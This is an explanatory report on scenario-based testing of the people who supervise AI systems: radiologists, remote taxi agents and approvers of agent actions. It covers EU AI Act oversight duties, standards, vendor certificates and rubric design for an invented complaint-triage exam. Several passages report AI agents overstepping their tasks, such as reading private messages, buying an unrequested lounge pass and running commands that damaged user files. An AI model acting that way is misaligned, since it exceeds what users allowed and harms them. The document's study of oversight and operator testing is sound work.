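# Scenario-based testing of the people who operate AI systems: pass-fail criteria and rubric design

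## Who the operators are and what a scenario test consists of

In a scenario-based test, an examiner puts a person in charge of an AI system, stages a situation in which the system may go wrong, and scores what the person does. Nuclear plants and airlines have long tested their staff this way. The practice is new for AI, and little research deals directly with certifying operators, so much of the evidence comes from older fields and does not always apply to AI.

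A scenario test assesses the *operator*, someone who runs, supervises or reviews an AI system while it is in use and can intervene. This definition covers very different jobs.

### Three operators

A radiologist reads mammograms with an AI tool that proposes a grade of suspicion for each one, but the radiologist makes the decision. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 40 cases, 12 of which carried a deliberately wrong AI grade. According to the summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of cases correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

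Some operators supervise AI systems remotely. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that the company, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. The agents do not drive. They respond to specific requests for information from a vehicle, and its software can use or reject their advice, as a company executive explains in Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*. In January 2026, a Waymo vehicle stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No". The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that the vehicle then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash, and human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo requires its agents to hold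 a driver's licence and checks their driving history, criminal record, drug use, colour vision and spatial recognition, but none of those checks measures how often an agent would give a wrong answer about a school bus.

The office worker approves or refuses the actions of an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks such as answering mail or booking travel. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Eleven were part of the task, and seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages and buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. Thirty of the 34 approved a phone call to the airport that nobody had requested. The worker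 wants the trip booked but also has to guard against overreach. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect this double role with "approval fatigue", in which people keep approving actions but stop looking at them. This worker is probably the least likely of the three operators to ever take an exam.

### What an operator has to be able to do

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Oversight succeeds when it makes harm less likely and less severe. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has assigned the role to someone and trained that person for it. The definition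 also covers developers who watch for slow decline in a model and compliance officers who enforce rules. Operators work in what the paper calls the real-time layer, where someone can still correct or stop a single output before it does damage.

This definition and the list of abilities in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act give a fairly stable set of demands. An operator must monitor the system, detect a wrong output, interpret it correctly, override it, and stop the system if necessary. A test must also check that the operator leaves correct outputs alone, which the Act's list omits, because an operator who rejected everything would never miss an error but would be useless. A *false alarm* is an intervention against a correct AI output. Yan's approvers produced one for about 6% of the required actions.

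The opposite failing is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It is easy to overcount. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with AI help. The model was wrong in 120 of them, and in 93 of those the pathologist's diagnosis matched the wrong output. But in 81 of the 93 the same pathologist had already been wrong without the AI. Only 12 had changed from right to wrong. A test that counts every agreement with an error as automation bias will therefore blame the machine's influence for what may be a plain lack of skill, unless the examiner also knows how the candidate performs unaided. (These were the model's natural errors, which probably fell on difficult cases. Errors that an examiner plants can sit on easy ones, and there the proportions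 may look quite different.)

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effectiveness that an examiner could demand, each harder than the last. *Handover* means that the operator takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The failure may be obvious, but the operator must understand the situation well enough to take over safely. *Error detection* means that the operator identifies inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it, often without an alarm. *Synergy* means that the operator corrects bad outputs and relies on good ones, to the point where person and system together outperform either alone.

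The difference between the first two levels is large. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants readily identified faulty code when a check visibly failed, but when the faulty code passed the visible checks, they found and fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. Handling every announced failure is therefore little evidence that a candidate can catch silent ones. Assessing synergy takes a lot more testing per candidate, because the examiner also needs the candidate's score alone and the system's score alone for comparison.

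### The parts of a scenario test

A *scenario* is a staged situation with fixed starting conditions, events and end point, in which an operator must act. The examiner draws each examination from a *scenario bank*, a maintained stock of scenarios. The Austin incident would make a reasonable test item. A bank for Waymo's agents should include school buses because Texas officials had already counted at least 19 illegal passes that school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). It also needs a matching scenario in which the bus is parked with its signals off, so that candidates don't learn to wait whenever they see a bus.

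*Starting conditions* are the circumstances when the scenario begins, such as where the vehicle is, which camera views the agent has, and how many requests the agent has already answered that day. *Events* are what happens after that and when, such as another car overtaking the bus or the vehicle's question reaching the agent. Some events are *planted errors*, wrong AI outputs that examiners deliberately insert into a test or live work, knowing the right answer. For example, in a harder version of the bus scenario, the vehicle might report that the bus is parked and that it will proceed unless the agent objects.

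The *expected actions* are what a competent operator would do, in this case look at the stop arms on camera and keep the vehicle where it is. Keeping it there is also a *critical task*, an action so important to safety that missing it weighs heavily on the result or decides it. Expected actions are hard to write down for a *judgement-heavy task*, such as assessing a borderline shadow on a scan, where competent experts can defend different actions and there is no single answer key. They are also hard to write down when good operators work in different ways. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes usage data for a coding agent whose experienced users approve fewer steps but interrupt more often. A test that scored only answers to approval prompts would give these users no credit for interrupting.

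A *boundary condition* is the observable limit, such as a time or a system state, after which an action counts as missed. Sherry and Bashatah, in *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, offer a way to set the time limits. Their evidence comes from aircraft and automated road vehicles. They measure the window between the trigger and the hazardous event, and require that

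detection time + reaction time + machine response time < available window

with some margin, over a range of repetitions, since both sides vary. They propose to accept a procedure if it comes too late in fewer than 0.1% of runs. The comparison also exposes scenarios that nobody could pass. In seven of the ten rear-end accidents that they could analyse, intervention was not possible at all, because the hazard appeared too late for the speed of the vehicle. A candidate who "fails" such a scenario has revealed nothing.

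The method also works well for remote supervisors, with the connection delay added. Senator Markey's office inquired into the remote operations of seven US companies and found that this delay varied between companies and that each was deciding for itself how much was safe. For the radiologist, a system state, such as the report having been sent with the error in it, makes a better boundary than a number of seconds.

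A *rubric* is a table that matches observed behaviour to a score on each competency. It might give full marks for checking the stop arms and answering correctly, and fewer for answering correctly without looking, since a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. Each score is supported by an *evidence bundle*, which contains the stored inputs, AI outputs, timed actions, stated reasons and system version that another person needs to check it. This evidence should be chosen carefully, because confidence and keyboard activity can both be poor guides to whether someone caught a defect. Dissanayake and colleagues separate perceived oversight (how careful people think they were), behavioural oversight (what they visibly did) and effective oversight (whether they resolved the defect). Of the missed defects with a confidence rating, 79% were rated 4 or 5 out of 5. People who caught the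 defect spent more of their time not typing, presumably because they were reading.

The last part is the *pass mark*, the score or set of conditions that separates pass from fail. For the remote agent, it could allow no missed critical tasks and limit false alarms.

Whether a result deserves any weight depends on two further properties, reliability and validity. *Reliability* is how far a score would stay the same with another rater, another scenario or another day. *Validity* is how well evidence and reasoning support a particular use of the score. A score can be reliable and still be a bad basis for a decision. Sherry and Bashatah give an example from aviation. Test pilots know which malfunction is coming and how to respond, while pilots on routine flights expect none, so test pilots' reaction times understate how long routine pilots would take. People taking an exam are closer to the test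 pilots because they expect to be tested.

### Checklists and empirical tests

Scenario testing is expensive, and an employer might reasonably ask whether a checklist would be enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of options from checklists to empirical testing. A checklist turns the legal requirements into items for an auditor, such as whether the overseer has received adequate training, whether the overseer has been made aware of the tendency to overtrust AI, and whether there is a stop button. Auditors know how to work this way and it costs little, but an organisation can satisfy every item and still employ an overseer who misses errors. The list also has no natural end, since one could always add another skill or a maximum shift length.

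Scenario tests are a form of empirical testing, in which overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. This requires people who can design and interpret such studies, and it often takes several studies to reach reliable conclusions. Results from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, for example after each software update or change of staff.

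Langer and colleagues suggest combining the checklist with empirical testing, for instance by running a test when the checklist result is unclear. That trigger seems wrong for operators. A checklist result is unclear when the paperwork is thin, but the dangerous workplace is one where the paperwork is complete, the stop button works and the overseer is well briefed, yet errors still get through. The checklist is more useful as a filter, since it can catch problems such as a missing stop button without a simulator.

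*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist for AI recruitment tools, and two of its items presuppose a test. One covers how the provider assessed whether the organisations using the system could properly interpret its output. The other covers how the provider reassesses oversight when the model, the data or the interface changes. A provider could complete either item with a written description, but only test results would make the answer convincing.

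### The person, the system and the arrangement

When a candidate misses a planted error, the cause may be the candidate, a screen that hid the error, or the sixty prompts that came before it. Testing the AI system means measuring how often its outputs are wrong, which requires no operator. Testing the person means comparing operators on the same system with the same interface and workload. Testing the arrangement means measuring how well the person, interface and workload perform together. The safety of the patient or the child getting off the bus depends on that combined performance.

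Workload alone can greatly change a score. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who approved the actions of the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and 13.6% of them caught it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in a low figure because it was promoting an automatic alternative to human approval, but that does not obviously explain the decline within sessions. A pass earned on the tenth prompt would therefore be a poor guide to how a candidate performs on the sixtieth.

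The design of the oversight system also affects how well operators perform, in ways that are hard to predict. Yan found that people who first set standing rules for their agent blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians' diagnostic accuracy dropped from 0.63 to 0.53 when they saw inaccurate AI predictions. Accuracy recovered to 0.62 when the system withheld uncertain predictions, but clinicians also missed more diagnoses. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues built a new interface for checking a web-browsing agent. Their 12 participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

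Sometimes the arrangement would cause any operator to fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, attributes 31 of them partly to approval prompts that showed a command without its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Gaube and colleagues set out preconditions for oversight that help to separate failures of the arrangement from failures of the operator. Whether the relevant information is available and whether the operator can feasibly intervene depend mostly on the arrangement. Noticing the cue and interpreting it depend more on the person, although a bad interface can interfere with both. An examiner should therefore confirm that the information was available and intervention was feasible before scoring anyone on whether they noticed the cue and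 interpreted it correctly.

To certify a person, the examiner has to fix and record the test conditions, such as the software version, the screen and the number of requests per hour. An employer who later changes the screen or doubles the load is relying on the certificate for conditions nobody tested. Even if the conditions stay the same, the candidate passed only a handful of staged situations, on one day, knowing it was an examination. This leaves open the question of when a pass justifies trusting that person with that system.

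## What laws and current certificates require operators to show

The European Union's AI Act will require organisations to put competent people in charge of certain AI systems, but it does not require those people to pass a test. In the United States, the standards agency NIST has suggested proficiency certificates since 2024, as a voluntary measure. Companies already sell certificates, mostly based on a multiple-choice exam, to people who build or manage AI agents.

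### The five abilities in Article 14

The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and Annex III lists those uses. Others are high-risk because they belong to a product that already needs safety approval, such as a medical device, and Annex I lists the product laws concerned. The *provider* develops the system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer* uses it. A hospital that buys a mammography tool is a deployer, and its radiologist is the person to whom it assigns oversight. (The Act also has the word "operator", but there it means the companies involved. Here it keeps the meaning of the person at the screen.)

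The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five abilities in paragraph 4, each to apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

Point (a) is to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, which includes detecting and addressing anomalies and unexpected performance. An examiner would have to test understanding and monitoring separately. A written exam can show whether a radiologist knows that a tool performs poorly on dense breast tissue, but testing whether she notices an error on the fortieth scan of the morning requires giving her a run of outputs to watch, some of them wrong and none of them flagged.

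Under point (b), the overseer should remain aware of the possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output, especially where the system gives recommendations for a human decision. This is the weakest of the five points, because a candidate can define automation bias correctly and still accept a wrong grade ten minutes later. A good test of this point would measure whether wrong suggestions change the candidate's decisions, and the word "remain" suggests measuring this late in a session as well as early.

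Point (c) is the ability to interpret the output correctly with the interpretation tools and methods available. For example, if a tool grades a scan 7 out of 10 for suspicion, a test could check whether the radiologist knows how often such scans turn out to show cancer. The reference to available tools is another reason to tie a test result to one interface.

Point (d) covers the decision not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A radiologist may decide against using a tool before it produces any output, for example because the scan came from a machine that the tool's developers never tried. She may also reverse an output after it has taken effect, perhaps by recalling a patient whom the hospital has already sent home. To test both kinds of decision, a scenario bank needs some items that start before there is an AI output and some that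 continue after the operator has approved or refused one.

Point (e), to intervene or to interrupt the system through a stop button or similar procedure, is the easiest to observe because the system can record the time of the action. The text also requires the system to halt in a safe state. A remote agent who stops a driverless taxi on a railway crossing has used the button correctly but left the passengers in danger, so the examiner should score where the vehicle ends up.

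The five points would make a decent syllabus, but paragraph 4 addresses the provider, who must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to do these things. A provider could comply fully even if nobody at the hospital that buys the system can do any of them.

Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data, for example by matching faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both. But both reviewers see the same proposed match and the same two similar faces, so their mistakes probably coincide more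 often than that. The rule therefore doesn't remove the need to know how good each reviewer is.

### The deployer's duty in Article 26

Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* comes closest to setting a requirement for operators, but it places the duty on deployers. They must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support. Of these, only competence concerns what the person can do. An employer can prove training from its records, and it grants authority and support itself. The article does not define "necessary" or mention a test, certificate or pass mark. Paragraph 3 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they implement the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. A hospital could therefore accept a degree, an interview or a simulator result as evidence of competence.

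Paragraph 5 also requires deployers to suspend use of a system, and to inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, when they have reason to consider that using it as instructed may present a risk. The operator will often be the first to see such a reason, so some scenarios should include reporting the problem as an expected action, in addition to correcting the individual output. Paragraph 6 requires deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. These logs could supply much of an evidence bundle, but a one-year certificate would outlast the minimum storage period, so an examiner who wants scores to remain checkable needs a separate copy.

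### What the 2026 amendments changed

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law signed on 8 July, postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same dates for the deployer's duty. The amendments published by EUR-Lex do not change the wording of either article.

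The dates do not apply to every system in use. If a provider lawfully put one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant deadline, it can market more units without additional obligations until the design changes significantly. Older systems may therefore stay in use for years alongside newer ones that must meet all the requirements.

The effect varies considerably between operators. The radiologist's tool will normally fall under the 2028 date. The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit certain articles, including Article 14, for products whose own safety law gives equivalent or higher protection, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. It cannot limit Article 26, so the hospital's duty to choose a competent overseer would remain.

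For the remote agent of a driverless taxi, the relevant product law is EU vehicle approval law. It belongs to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, a group of product laws for which most of the Act does not apply directly. Those laws are later to adopt requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15. These include Article 14, on designing systems for human oversight, but not Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group. It instructs the Commission to carry over the section containing Article 14, along with four other named articles, but not Article 26. A factory worker might therefore supervise an AI-driven machine that its maker designed for good oversight, while the AI Act places no duty on the employer to choose someone competent. Workplace safety law may fill part of that gap.

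The office worker whose agent books travel is probably not using a high-risk system. That leaves Article 4, on AI literacy, which covers providers and deployers of AI generally. Before the Omnibus rewrote it, they had to *ensure* that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. They must now take measures to *support the development* of that literacy, taking into account people's knowledge and experience and the context of use, but they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". According to the law's preamble, a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

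Article 4 can no longer be read as requiring a pass mark, because a pass mark is a specific level for an individual. Employers can still set their own. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings the member states together, must adopt recommendations with common objectives, and these could eventually serve as a rough syllabus. The preamble's reasoning is persuasive for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its advertisements, but less persuasive for a firm whose staff approve payments proposed by an AI agent, a task that can do real damage but is not listed in Annex III.

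### The standards on human oversight

Technical standards usually define what terms like "necessary competence" mean in practice. European standards bodies write *harmonised standards* at the Commission's request, and the EU then recognises them. If a provider follows one, its system is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

The European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, released it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026, with a public enquiry until 7 October. Oversight was originally covered in a broader document, along with logging and transparency. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, cites that document as under development in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025), written to help companies until the harmonised standards are approved. In February 2026, VDE still referred to the broader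 document in *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) and expected it to turn the legal duties into engineering and governance measures. Oversight has since become a separate third part.

The contents list published by DIN includes clauses on the reaction timeframe, overload and conflict, cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, training material for designated overseers, and competency requirements for manual reviewers of biometric matches. Clause 5.5.2 is titled "Testing for automation bias". That could mean testing an interface on a sample of users or testing each overseer, and only the second would resemble an operator examination. The first seems more likely, because Article 14 addresses the provider, who does not know which people a customer will hire. The clause is also short, since it starts on the same page as the clause before it and the two after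 it.

Objections to the draft may have little effect on the first edition. CEN and CENELEC (2025), two of the European standards bodies, adopted an exceptional, temporary measure to speed up their delayed AI standards. If the enquiry on a draft is positive, they can skip the formal vote, and they deal with the comments in the next version. If this shortcut applies to the oversight draft, an expert who asked in September 2026 for a performance test of overseers will have to wait for a second edition.

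ISO/IEC 42105, published as a draft international standard in DIN's *Information technology* (2025) with an enquiry until 16 February 2026, offers guidance on human oversight of AI systems. Because its title calls it guidance, it will presumably recommend practices rather than impose requirements. European standards bodies also write competence requirements for people in AI jobs. CEN's draft *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025) is one example, but ethicists do not have to respond within seconds, as the remote operator of a driverless taxi does.

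### NIST's suggested actions

Voluntary American guidance goes further on certification. In July 2024 NIST published AI 600-1, a profile that adapts its general framework for managing AI risk to generative AI. MAP 3.4 of the framework calls on organisations to define, assess and document processes for the proficiency of operators and practitioners, together with relevant standards and certifications. The profile suggests six actions under MAP 3.4.

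The third action is to develop certification programmes that test proficiency in managing the risks of generative AI and in interpreting content provenance, relevant to the specific industry and context. *Provenance* means where a piece of content came from and how it has changed since. Under the first two actions, organisations should evaluate whether operators and end users understand the origin of content, and should add digital content transparency to their training. This emphasis on provenance suits a newsroom that has to recognise a synthetic photograph. It offers little to a worker whose agent is about to buy an airport lounge pass, because the worker already knows where the purchase came from and has to judge whether anyone wanted it. A certificate for people who supervise agents would have to be based on the broader phrase about managing risks, which the profile leaves each industry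 to define.

Under the fourth action, a single line, organisations should "delineate human proficiency tests from tests of GAI capabilities" (GAI is generative AI). If an examiner scored only the final report that a radiologist and her tool produce together, the radiologist's score would rise whenever the vendor improved the tool, and a candidate who accepted every suggestion would score as well as the tool does. Examiners can separate the candidate's skill from the tool's by planting errors in the tool's suggestions. The fifth action, continual monitoring of how people and AI perform together, is the employer's job after the exam.

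Under the sixth, organisations should involve end users, practitioners and operators in prototyping and testing, and cover various scenarios such as crises or ethically sensitive contexts. The operators help to test the system, and nobody grades their performance. These sessions could also supply material for a scenario bank, since they would show where experienced people hesitate or disagree.

Action GV-2.1-003 comes closest in the NIST profile to describing an examination. It suggests processes to verify that the people who respond to incidents "demonstrate and maintain the appropriate skills and training". This implies that their skills should be checked more than once and that attending a course isn't enough. However, the action covers only incident response, so it may not apply to the person responsible for noticing that something has gone wrong.

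### Certificates on sale

Certiprof's *AI Agent Manager Professional Certification (AIAM™)* is the certificate whose description best matches an operator's job. The certification company offers it to managers and professionals who supervise, govern and measure AI agents in business. The exam has 40 multiple-choice questions, takes an hour online under remote supervision and costs 200 dollars. Candidates don't need experience or a training course.

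NVIDIA and Salesforce offer certificates for jobs related to operating AI systems. NVIDIA's agentic AI exam is for people who build agents, and the company expects candidates to have one to two years of work in AI. Salesforce's exam is for people who set up agents on its platform.

| Certificate | Who takes it | Format | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certiprof AI Agent Manager | People who supervise and govern agents | 40 multiple-choice questions in 60 minutes | Pass mark given both as 80% and as 28 of 40; valid for one year |
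| NVIDIA agentic AI, professional level | Developers of agents | 60–70 questions in 120 minutes | Valid for two years; renewal by retaking the exam |
| Salesforce Agentforce Specialist | People who configure agents | 60 scored multiple-choice questions, up to five unscored | Pass mark 73%; retake costs $100 |

Certiprof's specification for its certificate in supervising AI gives the pass mark as 28 correct answers out of 40, or 80%, but 28 is 70% and 80% would be 32. A candidate who has a 75% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, would pass about 82% of the time with a mark of 28 and about 30% of the time with a mark of 32. A notice above the specification says that AI generated the description and that it was "reviewed for accuracy", but the reviewer did not catch this error.

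The Certiprof and Salesforce exams include no observed performance. NVIDIA's allows two minutes or less per question, which is too short for a working session. These three vendor exams show that an agent-related certificate may sell without including such a session. They do not represent every certificate or licence in the field, and vehicle licensing in particular has a long tradition of practical tests.

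Multiple-choice questions can test parts of Article 14's list reasonably well, such as knowing a system's limitations or what automation bias is. They test detection poorly because candidates can see from the question where to look. Most of Anthropic's paid testers missed the dangerous command among their approval prompts. Far more of them would probably have chosen correctly if the command had appeared in an exam under the question "Which of these should you refuse?" Nuclear regulators address this problem by watching candidates handle staged faults on a simulator.

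Written exams are cheap, every candidate can face questions of similar difficulty, and no examiner's impression affects the mark. Salesforce may well use its unscored questions to try out new items before they count, which would be sensible for any scenario bank too. A written exam would also make a reasonable entry requirement for a scenario test, since candidates should know basics such as what the stop button does before they enter a simulator.

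ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people, would not by itself force a change of exam format. Its 2012 edition allows written, oral, practical or observational exams, provided the method is reliable and objective. The certification body must analyse the job and align the assessment with the competence the job needs. Results from different sittings must be comparable in content and difficulty. The body must also reaffirm at defined intervals, for instance with statistical data, that each exam is fair, valid and reliable. To protect impartiality, nobody may examine a candidate they have trained within the previous two years.

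A written exam for operators would be hard to justify with a job analysis. An honest analysis would find that a remote agent's work consists largely of looking at camera images and answering under time pressure, and a paper test matches that work poorly. Certiprof names a 2026 Harvard Business Review article by Srinivasan and Wei as the framework for the AI Agent Manager exam. Certiprof presents no analysis of what agent managers do all day, and no evidence that those who pass supervise agents better than those who fail.

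Under ISO/IEC 17024, a certification body is also expected to justify how long its certificates last, considering factors such as changes in technology and the risk posed by an incompetent person. Certiprof's one-year term and NVIDIA's two-year term are both long for AI agents, whose developers may replace the underlying model several times in that period. A fixed term is simple to administer, but for an operator who works with only one system, a significant update to that system would be a better reason to retest than the certificate's expiry date.

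## Theory: from a claim about competence to a scored record

A pass in a scenario test is a prediction about how someone will perform in real work. Specialists in educational and medical testing have worked out how to support such a prediction and where it tends to fail. They wrote about school pupils, dental hygienists and paramedics, so their reasoning applies to AI operators better than their numbers do.

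### The claim, the behaviour and the task

*On the structure of educational assessments* (Mislevy, Steinberg and Almond, 2003) describes *evidence-centred design*, a framework in which the designer starts with a claim about the person, then asks what behaviour would support it, and only then looks for a task that brings the behaviour out. An examiner who has just read about a dramatic AI failure will be tempted to do the reverse, staging the failure first and deciding afterwards what to score.

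A prototype licensing test for dental hygienists shows why the order matters. *Leverage Points for Improving Educational Assessment* (Mislevy, Steinberg and colleagues, 2003) describes how researchers first recorded hygienists at different levels of expertise working through cases. Novices usually noticed a shadow on an X-ray or an oddity on a chart, but they often failed to form a hypothesis that required combining the two. A case that tests this skill therefore has to spread its clues over several documents. A designer who started with a realistic patient could easily have put every clue on the X-ray, and the case would not have tested whether hygienists could combine sources.

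The designer also has to decide how finely to divide the claim. One overall measure of proficiency may be enough for a pass-or-fail decision. Separate measures of each skill are more useful for feedback, but each is less accurate.

A simulator can record thousands of clicks, most of them irrelevant. In *Psychometric Principles in Student Assessment*, Mislevy, Wilson and colleagues (2002) argue that data become evidence only when someone has established their relevance to a particular claim. They borrow the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's term *warrant* for the generalisation that connects the data to the claim. In a test of operators, a warrant might be that people who are good at finding errors look at the original document before accepting a doubtful summary.

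Every warrant has exceptions. In *Sociocognitive and Argumentation Perspectives on Psychometric Modeling in Educational Assessment*, Mislevy (2024) discusses a game in which students reduce pollution in a simulated city. A student who reasons well elsewhere may fail because he doesn't know the interface, misses some information or misunderstands the problem. To judge whether one of these explains a failure, an examiner needs to know what the candidate did, in what situation, and with what prior experience. In an interactive test, the situation partly depends on the candidate's earlier actions, since someone who works slowly at the start faces a longer queue later.

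### An overheating charger

In this invented example, a company that sells small electrical goods uses an AI agent to sort product complaints. The agent summarizes each complaint in one line, gives it a priority and sends it to a department. Low-priority complaints close automatically after a delay, and the customer receives a standard reply. A human reviewer supervises the agent and can change a priority, put a case on hold or stop the agent.

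The claim is that this reviewer, supervising this version of the agent at 30 cases an hour, finds wrongly sorted complaints and corrects them before the errors cause harm, while leaving correct outputs alone. The reviewer supports this claim by opening the original complaint when the summary may have left out something important, and by acting in time. The task must therefore include a summary that leaves out the important part.

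In the exam, the candidate reviews 40 cases in 80 minutes. Five of the cases, including case 23, contain planted errors, and experts have confirmed that the outputs in the other 35 are correct. The examiner replays stored outputs because a live agent might make an unplanned error.

| Part of the item | Case 23 |
|---|---|
| Cue | The customer complains at length about late delivery, then mentions that the charger's plug has turned brown and is too hot to hold. A photo shows the plug. The agent's summary is "late delivery, charger warm", with low priority. |
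| Expected action | Open the complaint, raise the priority to urgent and send the case to the product safety team. Putting it on hold and alerting a supervisor is also acceptable. |
| Boundary condition | The case appears at minute 44 and closes automatically at minute 52. |
| Pass | The case is still open after minute 52 because the candidate raised its priority or put it on hold. |
| Fail | The case closes at minute 52, even if the candidate raised the priority and then lowered it again. |
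| No score | The complaint or the photo did not load. |

Under the company's rules, any sign of heat damage is urgent, so the item has a clear answer. Reopening the case at minute 55 would be the right thing to do at work, but by then the customer has received a reply saying that chargers run warm in normal use and may have plugged the charger back in. A late correction therefore counts as a miss.

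At the planned pace of 30 cases an hour, eight minutes is enough for four cases, so a candidate who works strictly in order and has fallen four cases behind won't reach case 23 before it closes. Failing this candidate is fair because the claim includes that pace. The examiner should still distinguish a candidate who never opened the case from one who read about the brown plug and let the case close, since they need different training.

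To pass the session, a candidate must keep the charger case from closing, catch at least three of the other four planted errors and make no more than three false alarms. Keeping that case open is a critical task, so a good score elsewhere can't make up for failing it. Yan's untrained approvers wrongly refused about 6% of required actions, or about two in 35, so a limit of three is strict but not absurd. We would need a statistical analysis to estimate how often a competent reviewer would pass under these criteria.

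Only a change to a correct output's priority, destination or status counts as a false alarm. Rereading a complaint or asking a colleague doesn't, because counting them would penalize people for checking. The session also needs a counterpart to the parked school bus, so one of the 35 correct outputs should be a low-priority complaint about a charger that is only slightly warm.

### Three rubric rows and their records

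The pass and fail conditions determine whether the charger case ended safely, while the rubric shows more about how the candidate reached that outcome. The hygienists' test uses general scoring rules for every case, which its designers tailor to each patient. The same approach works here. The rubric can name a general competency, such as "detecting the error", and describe what it means for a brown plug.

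| Competency | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points | Records that count as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the error | Opens the complaint or photo, then challenges the low priority before minute 52 | Challenges the low priority without opening either | Accepts the low priority or does nothing before minute 52 | Complaint and photo as displayed; agent's summary and priority; timed log of what the candidate opened and changed |
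| Intervening safely | Case is open after minute 52, and the safety team or a supervisor has it | Case is open after minute 52, but the candidate has alerted nobody | Case closes at minute 52 | Timed log of changes; messages sent; case status just after minute 52; closure rule in force |
| Giving a reason | Note names the heat damage and where the complaint mentions it | Note names a danger but not its source | No note, or a note that the complaint contradicts | Note as typed, with its time; complaint and photo |

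To fill in the last column, the examiner has to decide in advance which data matter. No row includes mouse movements, so they can't affect the score, even if they make the candidate look busy or hesitant.

A computer can score the second row with an if-then rule. If the case is open after minute 52 and the safety team or a supervisor has it, the score is 2. If it is open and nobody else has it, the score is 1. Otherwise it is 0. Mislevy and colleagues call this an evidence rule, and their simplest example is the rule a machine uses to mark a multiple-choice answer. The third row needs a human rater, because there are many ways to describe a scorched plug.

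The school science rubric that Mislevy, Wilson and colleagues reproduce has a separate mark, X, for a student who had no opportunity to respond. An operator exam needs the same mark for a candidate who couldn't respond because a photo failed to load. If this happens on a critical task, the candidate should get a replacement case.

### The evidence bundle

"Evidence bundle" has no standard definition, and writers differ on which records it includes. Bouzoukas (2026) describes a useful model, the "evidence packet", in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*. The packet is the case file that results when a regulator asks a company to account for one decision that an AI influenced. It has four parts, and an examiner can adapt each of them.

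The *timed trail* contains the input, the system's output, the action taken and any human edits, all with timestamps. For case 23, it consists of the complaint, the agent's summary and priority, everything the candidate opened or changed, and the status of the case after minute 52. The clock's accuracy matters because if the log runs a minute slow, a candidate who acted at minute 52 and a half appears to have acted in time.

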